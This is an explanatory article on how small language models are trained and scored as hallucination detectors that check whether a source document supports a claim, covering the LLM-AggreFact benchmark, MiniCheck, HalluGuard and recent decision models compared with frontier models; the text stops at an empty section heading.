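# Small language models as hallucination detectors: where they match much larger models and where they fail

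## What does a hallucination detector check, and how is it scored?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that sometimes contains statements without any basis, which researchers call hallucinations. These range from an invented court case to a call to a programming function that does not exist, and many are hard to check because nobody has settled what to check them against. But models often work from a text supplied with their instructions, such as a news article to summarise, the transcript of a council meeting, or passages that a search system has fetched so that the model can answer a question from them (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). The large group of hallucinations that arise in this kind of work is easier to check, because a second program, called a hallucination detector, can compare the output with the supplied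 text.

The comparison has to be repeated many times for each text. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of model-written biographies of 110 to 150 words, which contain 26 to 41 separate facts each. Checking every fact in one biography against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. If each check needs a large commercial model, verifying a text can cost far more than writing it, which is why researchers are interested in whether a much smaller model can do the job.

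### A document and a claim go in, one label comes out

A detector takes a source document and a claim, which is usually one sentence of a model's output. It labels the claim "supported" if the document backs all of it and "unsupported" otherwise. Tang and colleagues write this as a function M(D, c), which equals 1 when document D supports claim c and 0 when it does not. When a claim comes with several documents, they run the function on each and accept the claim if at least one supports it.

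This set-up assumes that a single document can settle a claim and that each sentence makes sense by itself, but many sentences that begin with "She" or "This" don't. To address this, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite claims from seven datasets so that each could stand alone. The rewriting changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but did not improve GPT-4's average score as a detector. They still expect the step to matter in real systems.

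The requirement that the source support "all of the claim" is strict. In one of their examples, from a broadcast about airlines, a speaker called Lin reports that some airlines blame weather and labour problems, which they consider outside their control. Trippler, another speaker, agrees about the weather but not the labour problems. A model wrote in its summary that airlines consider both factors beyond their control "but experts disagree". Three of the four facts in that sentence are supported, but the transcript doesn't support the fourth, that experts disagree about the weather, so the whole sentence counts as unsupported.

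A claim can be true without being supported by the source document. Athens is the capital of Greece, but from 1827 to 1834 the capital was Nafplio, as *Hallucinations, Fact checking, Entailment and all that* points out in a discussion by Bespoke Labs, a company that makes small detectors. Suppose the source document is a history of those seven years that mentions only Nafplio, and the claim is "Athens is the capital of Greece". The claim is true, but nothing in the document supports it, so the correct label is "unsupported" and a detector that passes it has made an error. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) says outright that a claim is unsupported if it happens to be true but does not follow from the document.

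A sentence can also accurately report a source whose claims may be false. Wikipedia reports that Jim Marrs's book *Crossfire* gives accounts of people who said the FBI had intimidated them into altering facts about the Kennedy assassination. Anyone can check that sentence by opening the book, and its label does not depend on whether the FBI actually intimidated them.

*HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) uses one short news passage to show the ways a claim can relate to a document. According to the passage, Apple's shares hit record highs and briefly valued the company at $900 billion, after strong international sales beat Wall Street's forecasts. The claims below closely paraphrase those in the paper.

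| Claim | Relation to the passage | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's stock reached a record, valuing the company at $900 billion, after international sales beat expectations. | Faithful paraphrase | Supported |
| Apple's shares fell sharply and took the company's value below $600 billion. | Contradiction | Unsupported |
| Demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets helped to drive Apple's shares to a record. | Unsupported addition | Unsupported |

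The literature often calls a contradiction an "intrinsic" hallucination and an unsupported addition an "extrinsic" one. The iPhone claim may well be true, but the passage doesn't mention the iPhone X or emerging markets. The paraphrase isn't exact, because it drops the word "briefly", but Bergeron and colleagues still count it as fully supported. A stricter annotator might object, and small disagreements like this are part of the task.

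Most detectors give contradictions and additions the same label. Tang and colleagues dropped the separate class for contradictions because these are rare in their test data, while Bespoke Labs notes that some other models keep it. A merged label is less informative, as Bergeron and colleagues acknowledge about their own model, because an editor who sees "unsupported" beside a sentence cannot tell whether the document contradicts the claim or does not mention it.

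### Four forms of detector

The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Small detectors have fewer than ten billion, ranging from 355 million in the smallest MiniCheck models to nine billion in some recent detectors. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose the sizes of their commercial models, which are presumably much larger than the small detectors.

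The smallest detectors are classifiers of a few hundred million parameters. They score each pair of document and claim without writing an explanation. Tang and colleagues built two with 355 million parameters each on RoBERTa and DeBERTa, older networks for analysing text, and a third with 770 million on Flan-T5. Flan-T5 can generate text, but as a detector it only gives the probability that the answer is "1", meaning supported. None of these models takes a long document in one go, so Tang and colleagues split it into chunks of roughly 400 or 500 words or word fragments and check the claim against each chunk separately.

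A fine-tuned generative model is a text-writing model that has had further training on this one task. The best known is Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which has seven billion parameters. Ollama, which distributes software for running models on one's own computer, describes its use in *Reduce hallucinations with Bespoke-Minicheck* (2024). The document and the claim go into the prompt, and the model answers "Yes" or "No". In Ollama's example, the document is a sentence about students who meet in the school library to study for their final exams. The model answers "Yes" to the claim that the students are preparing for an examination and "No" to the claim that they are on vacation. HalluGuard, the four-billion-parameter model of Bergeron and colleagues, generates a chain of reasoning, then a label, then a justification that cites the document. Bergeron and colleagues require a fixed output format and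 score any departure from it as a mistake, so a detector of this type can lose points for bad formatting as well as bad judgement.

A general-purpose model can also check claims without special training. The user gives it the document and the claim in a prompt and asks whether the document supports the claim. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the page that introduces the field's public ranking, LLM-AggreFact, describes this as one of two general approaches. The other is to use a model designed for this task or a closely related one. Prompting works with models of any size, from Qwen3-4B, the model that was trained further to make HalluGuard, to frontier models, the strongest general-purpose models available at the time of a given study.

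Decision models, the newest form, return one of a fixed set of answers with a probability attached and write no text. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) illustrates their appeal with a customer who reports being charged twice for a subscription. The support system has to decide which team should take the message, how urgent it is and whether the customer wants a refund, and none of these questions needs a written answer. Checking whether a document supports a claim doesn't need one either. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) lists recent examples, including TypeSafe's Jev, Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1, Cloudflare's Clef and OpenAI's Decisions API.

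Only some decision models are small. Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4 has nine billion parameters, but nimble-v4-max, from the same family, has 27 billion, as do Clef and the current Decider. The leaderboard gives no size for Jev or d1-ultra, so their results are evidence about cheap detectors but not necessarily about small ones.

### Keep rate, catch rate and balanced accuracy

A detector can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a supported claim that the detector flags as unsupported. A miss is an unsupported claim that it passes as supported. Two rates describe how well it avoids them, and their mean is the standard score:

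- keep rate = supported claims passed ÷ all supported claims
- catch rate = unsupported claims flagged ÷ all unsupported claims
- balanced accuracy = (keep rate + catch rate) ÷ 2

Raw accuracy, the share of correct labels, is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. This is usually the case in model-written text, where most claims are supported. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) provide a stark example in *GauntletScore*, which tests a product they sell that combines several commercial models. The paper also reports how two of those models did alone. One of them, "Reader A", is a decision model whose name and size they withhold. Its results on 558 summaries of CNN news articles work out as follows.

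| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 488 | 13 | 501 |
| Unsupported claims | 36 | 21 | 57 |

Reader A labelled 488 + 21 = 509 of the 558 claims correctly, a raw accuracy of 91.2%, but it missed 36 of the 57 unsupported claims, which are the ones a detector is meant to find. A program that labelled every claim "supported" would have a raw accuracy of 89.8%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the keep rate, 488 ÷ 501 = 97.4%, and the catch rate, 21 ÷ 57 = 36.8%, so Reader A scores only 67.1%. The program that labels every claim "supported" has a keep rate of 100% and a catch rate of 0%, so it scores 50%, the same as flipping a coin for each claim.

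Papers on the subject usually call the keep rate the "true-positive rate" or "sensitivity", and the catch rate the "true-negative rate" or "specificity". "Positive" normally means "supported" here, whereas a positive medical test means that something is wrong. A "false positive" is therefore an unsupported claim that the detector misses. A clearer term, used by Do Rosario and Atef, is the "false-verification rate", the share of unsupported claims that a system approves, which is 100% minus the catch rate.

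Some papers depart from the convention of treating "supported" as the positive class. In one table, Bergeron and colleagues treat "hallucinated" as the positive class and report a true-positive rate of 77.7% and a true-negative rate of 90.7% for HalluGuard. This means that HalluGuard misses about 22% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects about 9% of supported ones. Under the usual convention, the same figures would mean that it rejects 22% of supported claims. The MiniCheck paper codes supported claims as 1, but its introduction calls for a low false-positive rate because most generated statements are correct. That argument only works if a false positive is a supported claim flagged as a hallucination. Balanced accuracy is the same whichever class is positive, so the headline score doesn't show which convention a paper uses.

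Both rates also depend on the threshold, the score above which a detector calls a claim supported. Raising it makes the detector stricter, so the catch rate rises or stays the same and the keep rate falls or stays the same. Tang and colleagues set the threshold at the midpoint of each detector's range, usually 0.5. They don't tune it for each dataset, reasoning that someone using a detector for a new purpose has no labelled examples to tune it with. When they tested such tuning, an older detector, SummaC-CV, rose from 62.1% to 71.3%, while their own 770-million-parameter model rose only from 74.7% to 75.1%. Saha has noticed people leaving decision models at the default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether it fits their task.

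Adjusting a threshold requires a score, and some general models do not output one. Do Rosario and Atef could get only labels from the frontier model in their study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, because its interface does not return the underlying probabilities. They chose not to ask the model for its confidence as a substitute, since stated confidence and computed probability measure different things.

### LLM-AggreFact, the common yardstick

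Nearly every comparison between small and large detectors uses LLM-AggreFact. Tang and colleagues assembled its first version from ten existing datasets in which people had labelled claims by comparing them with documents. The maintainers later added an eleventh, RAGTruth. Hobbs and Hinson count 29,320 claims in the current test portion, 22,832 of them supported and 6,488 unsupported. A separate development portion of similar size is for choosing prompts and thresholds.

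| Dataset | What the claims are | Test claims | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | Summaries of CNN news articles, several sentences each | 558 | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 49% |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Sentences from summaries of broadcast interviews | 726 | 24% |
| TofuEval-MeetB | Sentences from summaries of city council meetings | 772 | 19% |
| ClaimVerify | Sentences from generative search engines' answers, with the pages they cite | 1,088 | 27% |
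| LFQA | Sentences from long answers to everyday questions | 1,911 | 41% |
| ExpertQA | Sentences from answers to specialists' questions in 32 fields | 3,702 | 20% |
| RAGTruth | Claims from model answers based on retrieved text | 16,371 | 8% |
| REVEAL | Single steps of a model's reasoning, with Wikipedia paragraphs | 1,710 | 77% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts taken from model answers | 1,566 | 76% |
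| WiCE | Sentences from Wikipedia, with the web pages they cite | 358 | 69% |

The documents vary as much as the claims, averaging about 100 words in FactCheck-GPT and REVEAL, nearly 1,700 in WiCE and more than 1,800 in ClaimVerify. Only WiCE has human-written claims. Several of the original datasets had a middle label such as "partially supported", and Tang and colleagues changed all of these to "unsupported", following the rule that the document must support the whole claim. Expert annotators supplied the labels, though their judgements contain some errors.

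Tang and colleagues excluded HaluEval and SummEdits from their benchmark because the errors in those datasets came from models instructed to make them, and such errors look unnatural beside the ones that models make unprompted. They also excluded FActScore, a set of model-written biographies with human labels, because its annotators may have checked facts against different articles from the ones a detector would receive. Some of its labels therefore record whether a claim is true, but the benchmark tests whether a given document supports the claim.

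The headline score is the average of a detector's balanced accuracy on each of eleven datasets. Every dataset has the same weight, whatever its size, so RAGTruth, with 56% of the claims, and WiCE, with about 1%, each contribute 9% of the score. A single claim affects the score most when its dataset has few claims of the same kind, supported or unsupported. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, so a detector that catches 13 more of them, with everything else unchanged, gains a full point on a benchmark of 29,320 claims. Hobbs and Hinson's product beats Reader A by 1.66 points over all eleven datasets, but by only 0.90 without AggreFact-CNN.

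A detector's score also depends on how the results are averaged. Do Rosario and Atef drew 45 claims from each dataset and found a balanced accuracy of 73.3% for Jev under the standard rule. When they pooled the same 495 claims, with the same labels, and computed the two rates once, Jev scored 79.3%. In the pooled set, the datasets with the most supported claims largely determine the keep rate and those with the most unsupported claims largely determine the catch rate, so weak results on a dataset's rarer label have little effect on the score.

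Adding RAGTruth also changed the average scores. Claude 3 Opus averaged 74.1% on the original ten datasets and 74.8% on all eleven. Its results on the original ten were identical, but its average rose because it does better on RAGTruth than on most of the others. Scores from the 2024 paper are therefore not directly comparable with those on the current leaderboard. The leaderboard also doesn't include margins of error. Hobbs and Hinson calculated one for their own average of 79.51% by rescoring thousands of random resamples of the claims, which gave a 95% interval of 78.47% to 80.53%.

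## How is a small model trained to check claims?

Most early detectors were trained on an older task called natural language inference, or entailment. A model reads a premise and a hypothesis, both usually short, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves the question open. This resembles checking a claim against a document, and large labelled datasets already existed, but the resulting detectors were weak. In *MiniCheck*, Tang and colleagues tested an 11-billion-parameter model trained on 1.7 million such examples. Its balanced accuracy on the original ten datasets of LLM-AggreFact was 61.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of the older detectors, AlignScore, reached 70.4% after training on 4.7 million examples.

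Tang and colleagues blame two features of the task: a model-written sentence often contains several facts, and each fact may depend on several sentences of the document. The airline summary from the previous section, with its four facts, has both problems. In the transcript, Trippler first says "I believe those are in their control" and only then adds "Weather, I understand". A detector that matched the summary with the first remark alone could conclude that Trippler rejects both of the airlines' excuses, the weather and the labour problems. To find the error, it must also recognise that Trippler accepts the weather excuse in the second remark.

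Examples like this were scarce. People can label real errors, but slowly, and most of the datasets they had produced were meant for testing. Having a large model label real cases was also difficult, because such cases are hard to collect. In ExpertQA, for instance, specialists wrote the questions. Tang and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 to generate examples from scratch, in two ways.

### Starting from a claim

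One method starts with a human-written claim and creates documents based on it. The claim might be "Ada Holm designed the bridge, which opened in 1932."

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into its facts: Ada Holm designed the bridge, and the bridge opened in 1932.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the date, they might be "The bridge opened in the same year as the railway station" and "The railway station opened in 1932".
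3. GPT-4 writes a document that conveys all four sentences in its own words, with instructions not to state the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document from the same material minus one sentence, say the one that dates the railway station. Now nothing fixes the year of the bridge, so the claim is unsupported.
5. The researchers recombine the facts into smaller claims and pair these with the documents too. The document without the station's date still supports "Ada Holm designed the bridge", but not "The bridge opened in 1932".

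Step 4 can fail if the remaining material still implies the missing fact. GPT-4 therefore checks whether the other sentence of the pair and the claim's other facts together imply it, and the researchers keep the document only if the answer is no. They run this check on a few short sentences rather than the whole document because GPT-4 is more accurate on short texts.

A claim with two facts can yield 15 examples in this way. Each of five documents (the complete one and four that are each missing one sentence) is paired with each of three claims (each fact alone and both together). The document supports the claim in seven of these pairs and fails to support it in the other eight.

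These examples are useful because they differ so little. The complete document and the one without the station's date share their subject, their names and most of their content, yet they carry opposite labels for the same claim. Only the missing evidence separates them, so training pushes the model to look for that evidence instead of checking whether the document is about the right bridge or counting shared words. The smaller claims have the same effect by varying the claim instead of the document. One document supports "Ada Holm designed the bridge" but not the longer claim, so the model has to check every fact before it answers.

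### Starting from a document

Documents that GPT-4 writes on request don't look much like news articles or meeting transcripts. The other method starts with a human-written document. Tang and colleagues divide it into three parts of about equal length and have GPT-4 summarise each part in one sentence. They assume the summaries are correct, since large models rarely make mistakes with such short texts, and then split the summaries into facts and smaller claims as before.

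The next step is to delete the sentences of each part one at a time. After each deletion, an automatic check tests which facts the shortened text still supports. A claim is labeled supported if the text supports all its facts, and unsupported otherwise. Deleting an irrelevant sentence doesn't change the label, so the model also learns that a shorter document can still support a claim.

The researchers also check each summary against the two parts of the document that it does not summarise. Articles tend to repeat their main points in different words, so another part may support the summary indirectly or only in part. These pairs make harder examples because the wording of the claim no longer closely matches the text.

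### What the manufactured examples added

The two methods together produced 14,000 examples, about 7,000 each. For the DeBERTa and Flan-T5 versions of MiniCheck, Tang and colleagues added 21,000 examples from ANLI, an entailment dataset in which people wrote hypotheses to fool existing models. They chose examples that had fooled the models, and found that using more of ANLI did not help. The RoBERTa version started from AlignScore and was trained further on just the 14,000 manufactured examples. This raised its balanced accuracy from 70.4% to 72.7%, using a dataset only 0.3% the size of the one AlignScore had already been trained on.

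Retraining the 770-million-parameter Flan-T5 version with parts of the data left out showed which data mattered. The model scored 59.9% with the ANLI examples alone, 71.5% with the claim-first examples added, and 72.7% with the document-first examples added instead. With all three sets, it scored 74.7%, close to GPT-4.

The gain of nearly 15 points overstates how much better the model became at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. With the threshold tuned for each dataset, the version trained on ANLI alone rose to 69.1% and the full version to 75.1%, a difference of six points. More than half of the original gap therefore came from scores that fell on the wrong side of 0.5, and correcting those is useful but doesn't make the model better at telling the claims apart.

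The elaborate recipe seems necessary. Tang and colleagues also tried simpler ones, in which GPT-4 wrote supporting and non-supporting documents directly from a prompt, or inserted errors into summaries. They tested the resulting models on held-out manufactured examples. A model trained on inserted errors did worse than chance on the claim-first examples. But models trained on 7,000 examples from either of the full methods beat all the older detectors on examples from the other method.

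The models improved even though about one in five of their training labels was wrong or debatable. Three of the researchers labelled 80 of the examples without seeing the automatic labels, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The automatic labels matched their final verdict 80% of the time for the claim-first examples and 78% for the document-first ones. The individual researchers matched it only somewhat more often, at 85% and 88%. One disputed claim was that a woman lived with and later married James Ballard in the village of Spean Bridge. The document says the couple lived there after the wedding but doesn't say where they married. A reader might reasonably assume the wedding was there too, but annotators tend to disagree about whether a reasonable assumption is enough to support a claim.

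### Does it help to split the claim first?

If sentences are hard to check because they contain several facts, an obvious remedy is to split them during checking as well as when making training data. Earlier researchers had recommended this, and Tang and colleagues tested it on nine of their ten datasets, leaving out FactCheck-GPT because its claims are already single facts. They split each claim, usually into two to four facts, had the detector check each fact separately, and accepted the claim only if every fact passed.

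| Detector | Whole claim | Split into facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 75.6% |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| SummaC-CV | 62.1% | 58.8% |

Splitting claims into individual facts barely changed GPT-4's score, helped some small detectors slightly and hurt others, and required two to four times as many checks. One likely reason is that errors accumulate. A detector that correctly passes 95% of supported facts will pass only about 81% of supported claims with four facts, if its errors are independent. The extra checks give it more chances to catch an unsupported fact but also to raise a false alarm. Splitting still tells an editor which part of a sentence failed, and it may also be needed to find the right documents.

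### Teaching a model to give reasons

Because HalluGuard, the detector of Bergeron and colleagues, gives reasons for its labels, its training data had to include reasoning too.

Bergeron and colleagues started with 250,000 English web pages and kept 86,024 after removing unsafe, badly written and repetitive text. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B rewrote each page in one of 18 styles, so that the detector would not learn from web prose alone. The same model then wrote one claim for each page. Half the claims were supported by the text, a quarter contradicted it and a quarter added information it did not support.

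Next, two models from the same family, Qwen3-32B (32 billion parameters) and Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion), answered the same question about each page and claim. Training would treat the larger model's answer as preferred and the smaller model's as rejected. The researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was better, then filtered out cases where this looked doubtful. They first dropped cases in which the larger model's label disagreed with the label the claim had been written to fit, which left 83,020. Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral Large 2 then compared the two answers without being told which model had written each, and the researchers trained only on the 75,360 cases in which both judges chose the larger model's answer. Llama-3.3-70B had also written the claims, so it was not an entirely independent judge.

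To check the assumption, two human experts compared 100 of these pairs. They agreed on 75, and in 71 of those they preferred the larger model's answer.

Bergeron and colleagues built HalluGuard by training Qwen3-4B with odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). ORPO makes the preferred answer more probable, as ordinary fine-tuning does, and also widens the gap between its odds and those of the rejected answer. HalluGuard's training contrasts two answers to one question, unlike MiniCheck's, which contrasts two documents for one claim. The results below are from the preprint, which also reports the effect of removing one ingredient at a time.

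| Version | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before the extra training | 73.8% |
| HalluGuard | 75.7% |
| Without the two judges' filter | 75.3% |
| With reasoning switched off | 67.6% |
| With ordinary fine-tuning in place of ORPO | 48.1% |

This work improved on the starting model by 1.9 points overall. Scores rose by 11.2 points on WiCE and 8.8 on ClaimVerify but fell by 3.8 on AggreFact-CNN. Bergeron and colleagues report a higher overall score of 77.1% in the version published in July 2026.

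HalluGuard's strict output format is a more plausible explanation for the fall from 73.8% to 48.1% than ordinary fine-tuning on good answers making the model worse than chance. A model that often breaks the format can easily score below 50%. Qwen3-0.6B, the source of the rejected answers, scored 35.0% under the same rule. Some of what ORPO taught may therefore have been how to follow the format.

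The eight-point loss without reasoning is more believable, and on RAGTruth the loss was 21.8 points. But the detector in this experiment had been trained to reason and was then prevented from doing so. We can't infer from this how well the same model would do if it had been trained to answer directly.

*ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) ran that comparison on a model with one billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini wrote step-by-step reasoning for 30,400 labelled claims, and the researchers kept the 24,100 cases in which it reached the correct label. The small model scored 78.1% when trained to write the reasoning before its answer, but 57.5% when trained on the same cases without the reasoning, hardly better than the 55.7% it scored untrained. Prompting the untrained model to think step by step lowered its score to 51.4%. The training claims came from the development portion of LLM-AggreFact,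 which draws on the same datasets as the test portion, so the 78.1% is not comparable with the scores of MiniCheck or HalluGuard. The comparison between the two trained versions is still fair, because both had the same advantage.

Small detectors don't necessarily need to reason in writing. MiniCheck's classifiers have a third of a billion parameters and score above 72% without writing anything. Rao and colleagues' answer-only model has three times as many parameters but did much worse, which suggests that something about its training suited it badly. Their reasoning model was most accurate when its reasoning was of medium length. It tended to accept claims too readily when its reasoning was very short and to reject them when it was very long, though harder claims may have prompted longer reasoning.

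Other researchers have tried to improve the model's reasoning. *RLSeek* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning method that requires a model to quote the source at every step of its check, and reports better detection of unsupported passages on RAGTruth and a news dataset. *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies* (2026) combines fine-tuning with a stage in which small models revise their own judgements. These models performed about as well as strong baselines and gave reasons for their labels.

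### Longer chains of evidence

In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether MiniCheck's training data was hard enough. They used GPT-4o to extract relations between pairs of people, places or things from documents, then counted how many linked relations each supported claim depended on. The share of claims that needed three or more was 6% in MiniCheck's document-first data, compared with 16% to 25%, depending on the task, in RAGTruth, whose claims come from real model output.

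To address this, the researchers built claims from chains of relations. GPT-4o extracts the relations from a document, a program picks out a chain of three or four, and GPT-4o writes a claim that covers the whole chain. To make an unsupported example, GPT-4o removes one of the relations from the document. The way each example is made determines its label, so no model has to judge whether the document supports the claim. The researchers produced about 2,000 examples this way. They made another 14,600 from existing collections of questions that take several steps to answer, turning each question and its answer into a statement.

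They added these to MiniCheck's data and trained the same three kinds of model. With thresholds tuned for each dataset, the RoBERTa version's score rose from 74.4% to 75.4%, the Flan-T5 version's from 75.5% to 76.7%, and the DeBERTa version's from 74.1% to 77.2%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could partly be luck.

Lei and colleagues also tested whether the detectors combine evidence from different sentences. They took supported claims from WiCE that depend on more than one sentence and deleted a necessary sentence from each document. A detector that combines the evidence should pass the claim before the deletion and flag it afterwards. MiniCheck's DeBERTa version did both for 26.5% of the claims, and FactCG's did so for 33.9%. After the deletion, FactCG's DeBERTa version still passed 55% of the claims it had initially passed.

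This result is sobering because both detectors had trained on examples of this kind. They had evidently learned something from the missing sentences, but they still often accepted claims that only looked right. The RoBERTa version of FactCG got no more pairs right overall than MiniCheck's, although it flagged 54% of the claims it had passed at first, compared with 34% for MiniCheck's. It had become stricter, and passed only about 45% of the intact, supported claims, compared with 71% for MiniCheck's.

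### Detectors that read a model from the inside

Decision models write no text, and MiniCheck's Flan-T5 version comes close to being one. In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) measured what a model gains by judging claims without writing text. To a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, they attached a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each word. They trained the classifier and the model together, so that the model could still write while its activations came to separate supported words from unsupported ones.

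Ridder and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unsupported item as more suspicious than a random supported one. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, and guessing gives 0.5. The combined model scored 0.927. Removing its ability to write and training it for detection alone raised the score only slightly, to 0.931, or 0.937 when they also moved the classifier to the last layer. Training the model and classifier together helped more, raising the AUC for Llama-2-7B from 0.789 to 0.896.

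Another approach leaves the small model unchanged and measures its internal activity as it reads. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, fed documents and finished answers through seven models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded, among other things, how much attention each part of the network gave to the document while processing the answer. The idea is that a model attends less to the document when it processes an unsupported sentence. A separate classifier, trained on 72,135 examples, turned these measurements into a verdict.

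On RAGTruth, the best set-up for each of the seven models had an AUC between 0.81 and 0.84. An earlier method, ReDeEP, scored 0.73 and needs access to the model that wrote the answer, which Singh and colleagues' method does not. Their detectors did less well on LLM-AggreFact, where their balanced accuracy was 67% to 70%, five to eight points below MiniCheck's Flan-T5 version. The researchers attribute this to document length, because they had cut training documents off at 1,200 characters, while those in the benchmark average about 3,000. Between six and nine of their measurements also reversed direction, so values that had indicated an unsupported claim in training indicated a supported one in the test. The good results are not due to the activations alone, because the classifier also uses the score of another trained detector, Vectara's HHEM.

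The last method needs no training at all. A language model assigns a probability to every word it reads, given the text before it. If a sentence depends on the document, its words should become less probable when the document is taken away. If the sentence came from general knowledge or guesswork, removing the document should make little difference. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, measures this as

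gap = average over the words of a sentence of [log p(word, with the document) − log p(word, without it)]

and flags sentences with a small gap. Earlier researchers had used the same comparison to score whole answers. Bouke scored each sentence separately, which raised the AUC on RAGTruth from 0.690 to 0.745 with a 14-billion-parameter model. The five smaller models scored between 0.717 and 0.733, against 0.597 to 0.666 for perplexity, which only measures how surprising the sentence is with the document present.

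The method can also suggest which passage supports a sentence by removing one piece of the document at a time. Three annotators checked the suggested passages for 120 supported sentences and found that 82.5% of the passages supported the sentence at least partly.

Trained detectors remain better than Bouke's method. On the same sentences, MiniCheck had an AUC of 0.831 when given the whole document, and a 14-billion-parameter model asked whether each sentence was supported had 0.853. Adding Bouke's measurements to either one did not improve it. The method is weaker because it measures how much a sentence's probability depends on the document, not whether the sentence agrees with it. It can miss an unsupported sentence on the document's subject, since that sentence may also become less probable when the document is removed. It can also flag a correct answer that the model has memorized, since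 the answer's probability may hardly change. The method did worst on short factual questions, where its AUC fell to 0.603.

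## How close do small detectors come to much larger models?

Small detectors matched the strongest general-purpose models in balanced accuracy in 2024, but they have improved little since. In November 2026, the best small detector on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard scored 77.8%, 0.4 points more than the best one of 2024. The five systems above it scored between 78.5% and 79.5%.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

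In *MiniCheck*, Tang and colleagues compared their three detectors with eight large models of the time on the original ten datasets. GPT-4 scored highest, with 75.3%. The Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck, with 770 million parameters, came second with 74.7%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus (74.1%) and Mistral Large (73.4%). The other five large models, including GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, scored 70.7% or less, below all three versions of MiniCheck.

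The table shows how later small detectors did beside larger models. All rows except the first use the current eleven datasets.

| Date | Small detector | Score | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (ten datasets) | MiniCheck, Flan-T5, 770 million | 74.7% | GPT-4 75.3%, Claude 3 Opus 74.1% (sizes undisclosed) |
| 2024 | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 77.4% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 77.2%, GPT-4o 75.9% (sizes undisclosed), Mistral Large 2 (123 billion) 76.5%, Llama-3.1-405B 74.4% |
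| 2025 | Granite Guardian 3.3, 8 billion | 76.5% | As in the row above |
| July 2026 | HalluGuard, 4 billion | 77.1% | GPT-4o 75.9% |
| November 2026 | nimble-v4, 9 billion | 77.8% | nimble-v4-max 79.5%, Clef 79.0%, Decider v1.2 78.7% (27 billion each), Jev 78.7%, d1-ultra 78.5% (sizes undisclosed) |

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B ranked first on the leaderboard when it appeared, ahead of every commercial model on it. The LLM-AggreFact page attributes its success to Bespoke Labs' method of preparing the training data, which the company keeps secret. Llama-3.1-405B generated that data but scores three points lower as a detector than the small model trained on it. The small model may do better because its training examples were more reliable than the large model's verdicts on full documents. This could be the case if Bespoke Labs followed the MiniCheck recipe, which uses a large model mostly to write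 texts and check short passages.

Neither Granite Guardian 3.3, a detector from IBM, nor HalluGuard overtook it. The published version of HalluGuard scores 77.1%, which Bergeron and colleagues compare with GPT-4o's 75.9%. The comparison is accurate, but the leaderboard's GPT-4o entry is the May 2024 version, which was two years old by July 2026.

The top of the ranking changed in autumn 2026. TypeSafe launched its decision model Jev on 15 September, and Le Fil IA's *20 alternatives à Jev* (2026) counted at least twenty competitors about four weeks later. Cloudflare announced Clef on 1 October, in 27-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions. By 15 November, when Hobbs and Hinson last checked the leaderboard, decision models held the top six places. Only one of the six, nimble-v4, is known to be small.

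### Small detectors beside a 2026 frontier model

None of those six systems is a general-purpose frontier model. The best evidence on how small detectors compare with one comes from "Reader C", an unnamed frontier model of undisclosed size that Hobbs and Hinson use in their product. On its own, Reader C scored 79.6% on a sample of 2,992 claims, nearly two points above nimble-v4's score on the full set of 29,320. The product and its two decision models each scored 0.5 to 0.8 points higher on the sample than on the full set, so the sample was a little easier. If the same held for Reader C, it would score about 79% on the full set, a little over one point above nimble-v4.

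Do Rosario and Atef, who work for CustomGPT.ai, tested Jev against OpenAI's frontier model GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims. Jev scored 73.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8%, a difference far too small to matter in a sample of that size. The same version of Jev has 78.7% on the leaderboard, so these scores are useful only for comparing the two models with each other, not for estimating where either would rank there. The result is evidence that a cheap detector can keep up with a frontier model, but not necessarily that a small detector can.

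Neither test did much to get the best performance from its frontier model. Hobbs and Hinson gave Reader C one instruction and had it read each claim once. In the other test, Do Rosario and Atef ran GPT-6 Astra mainly at low reasoning effort, and in 407 of the 495 cases it did no internal reasoning before answering. High effort raised the score only to 74.1%, but the prompt still told the model not to write out its reasoning, and they did not test a prompt that invited it to. A frontier model with more freedom might do better, which would make the gap between it and small detectors larger than these figures suggest.

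### Comparable and incomparable scores

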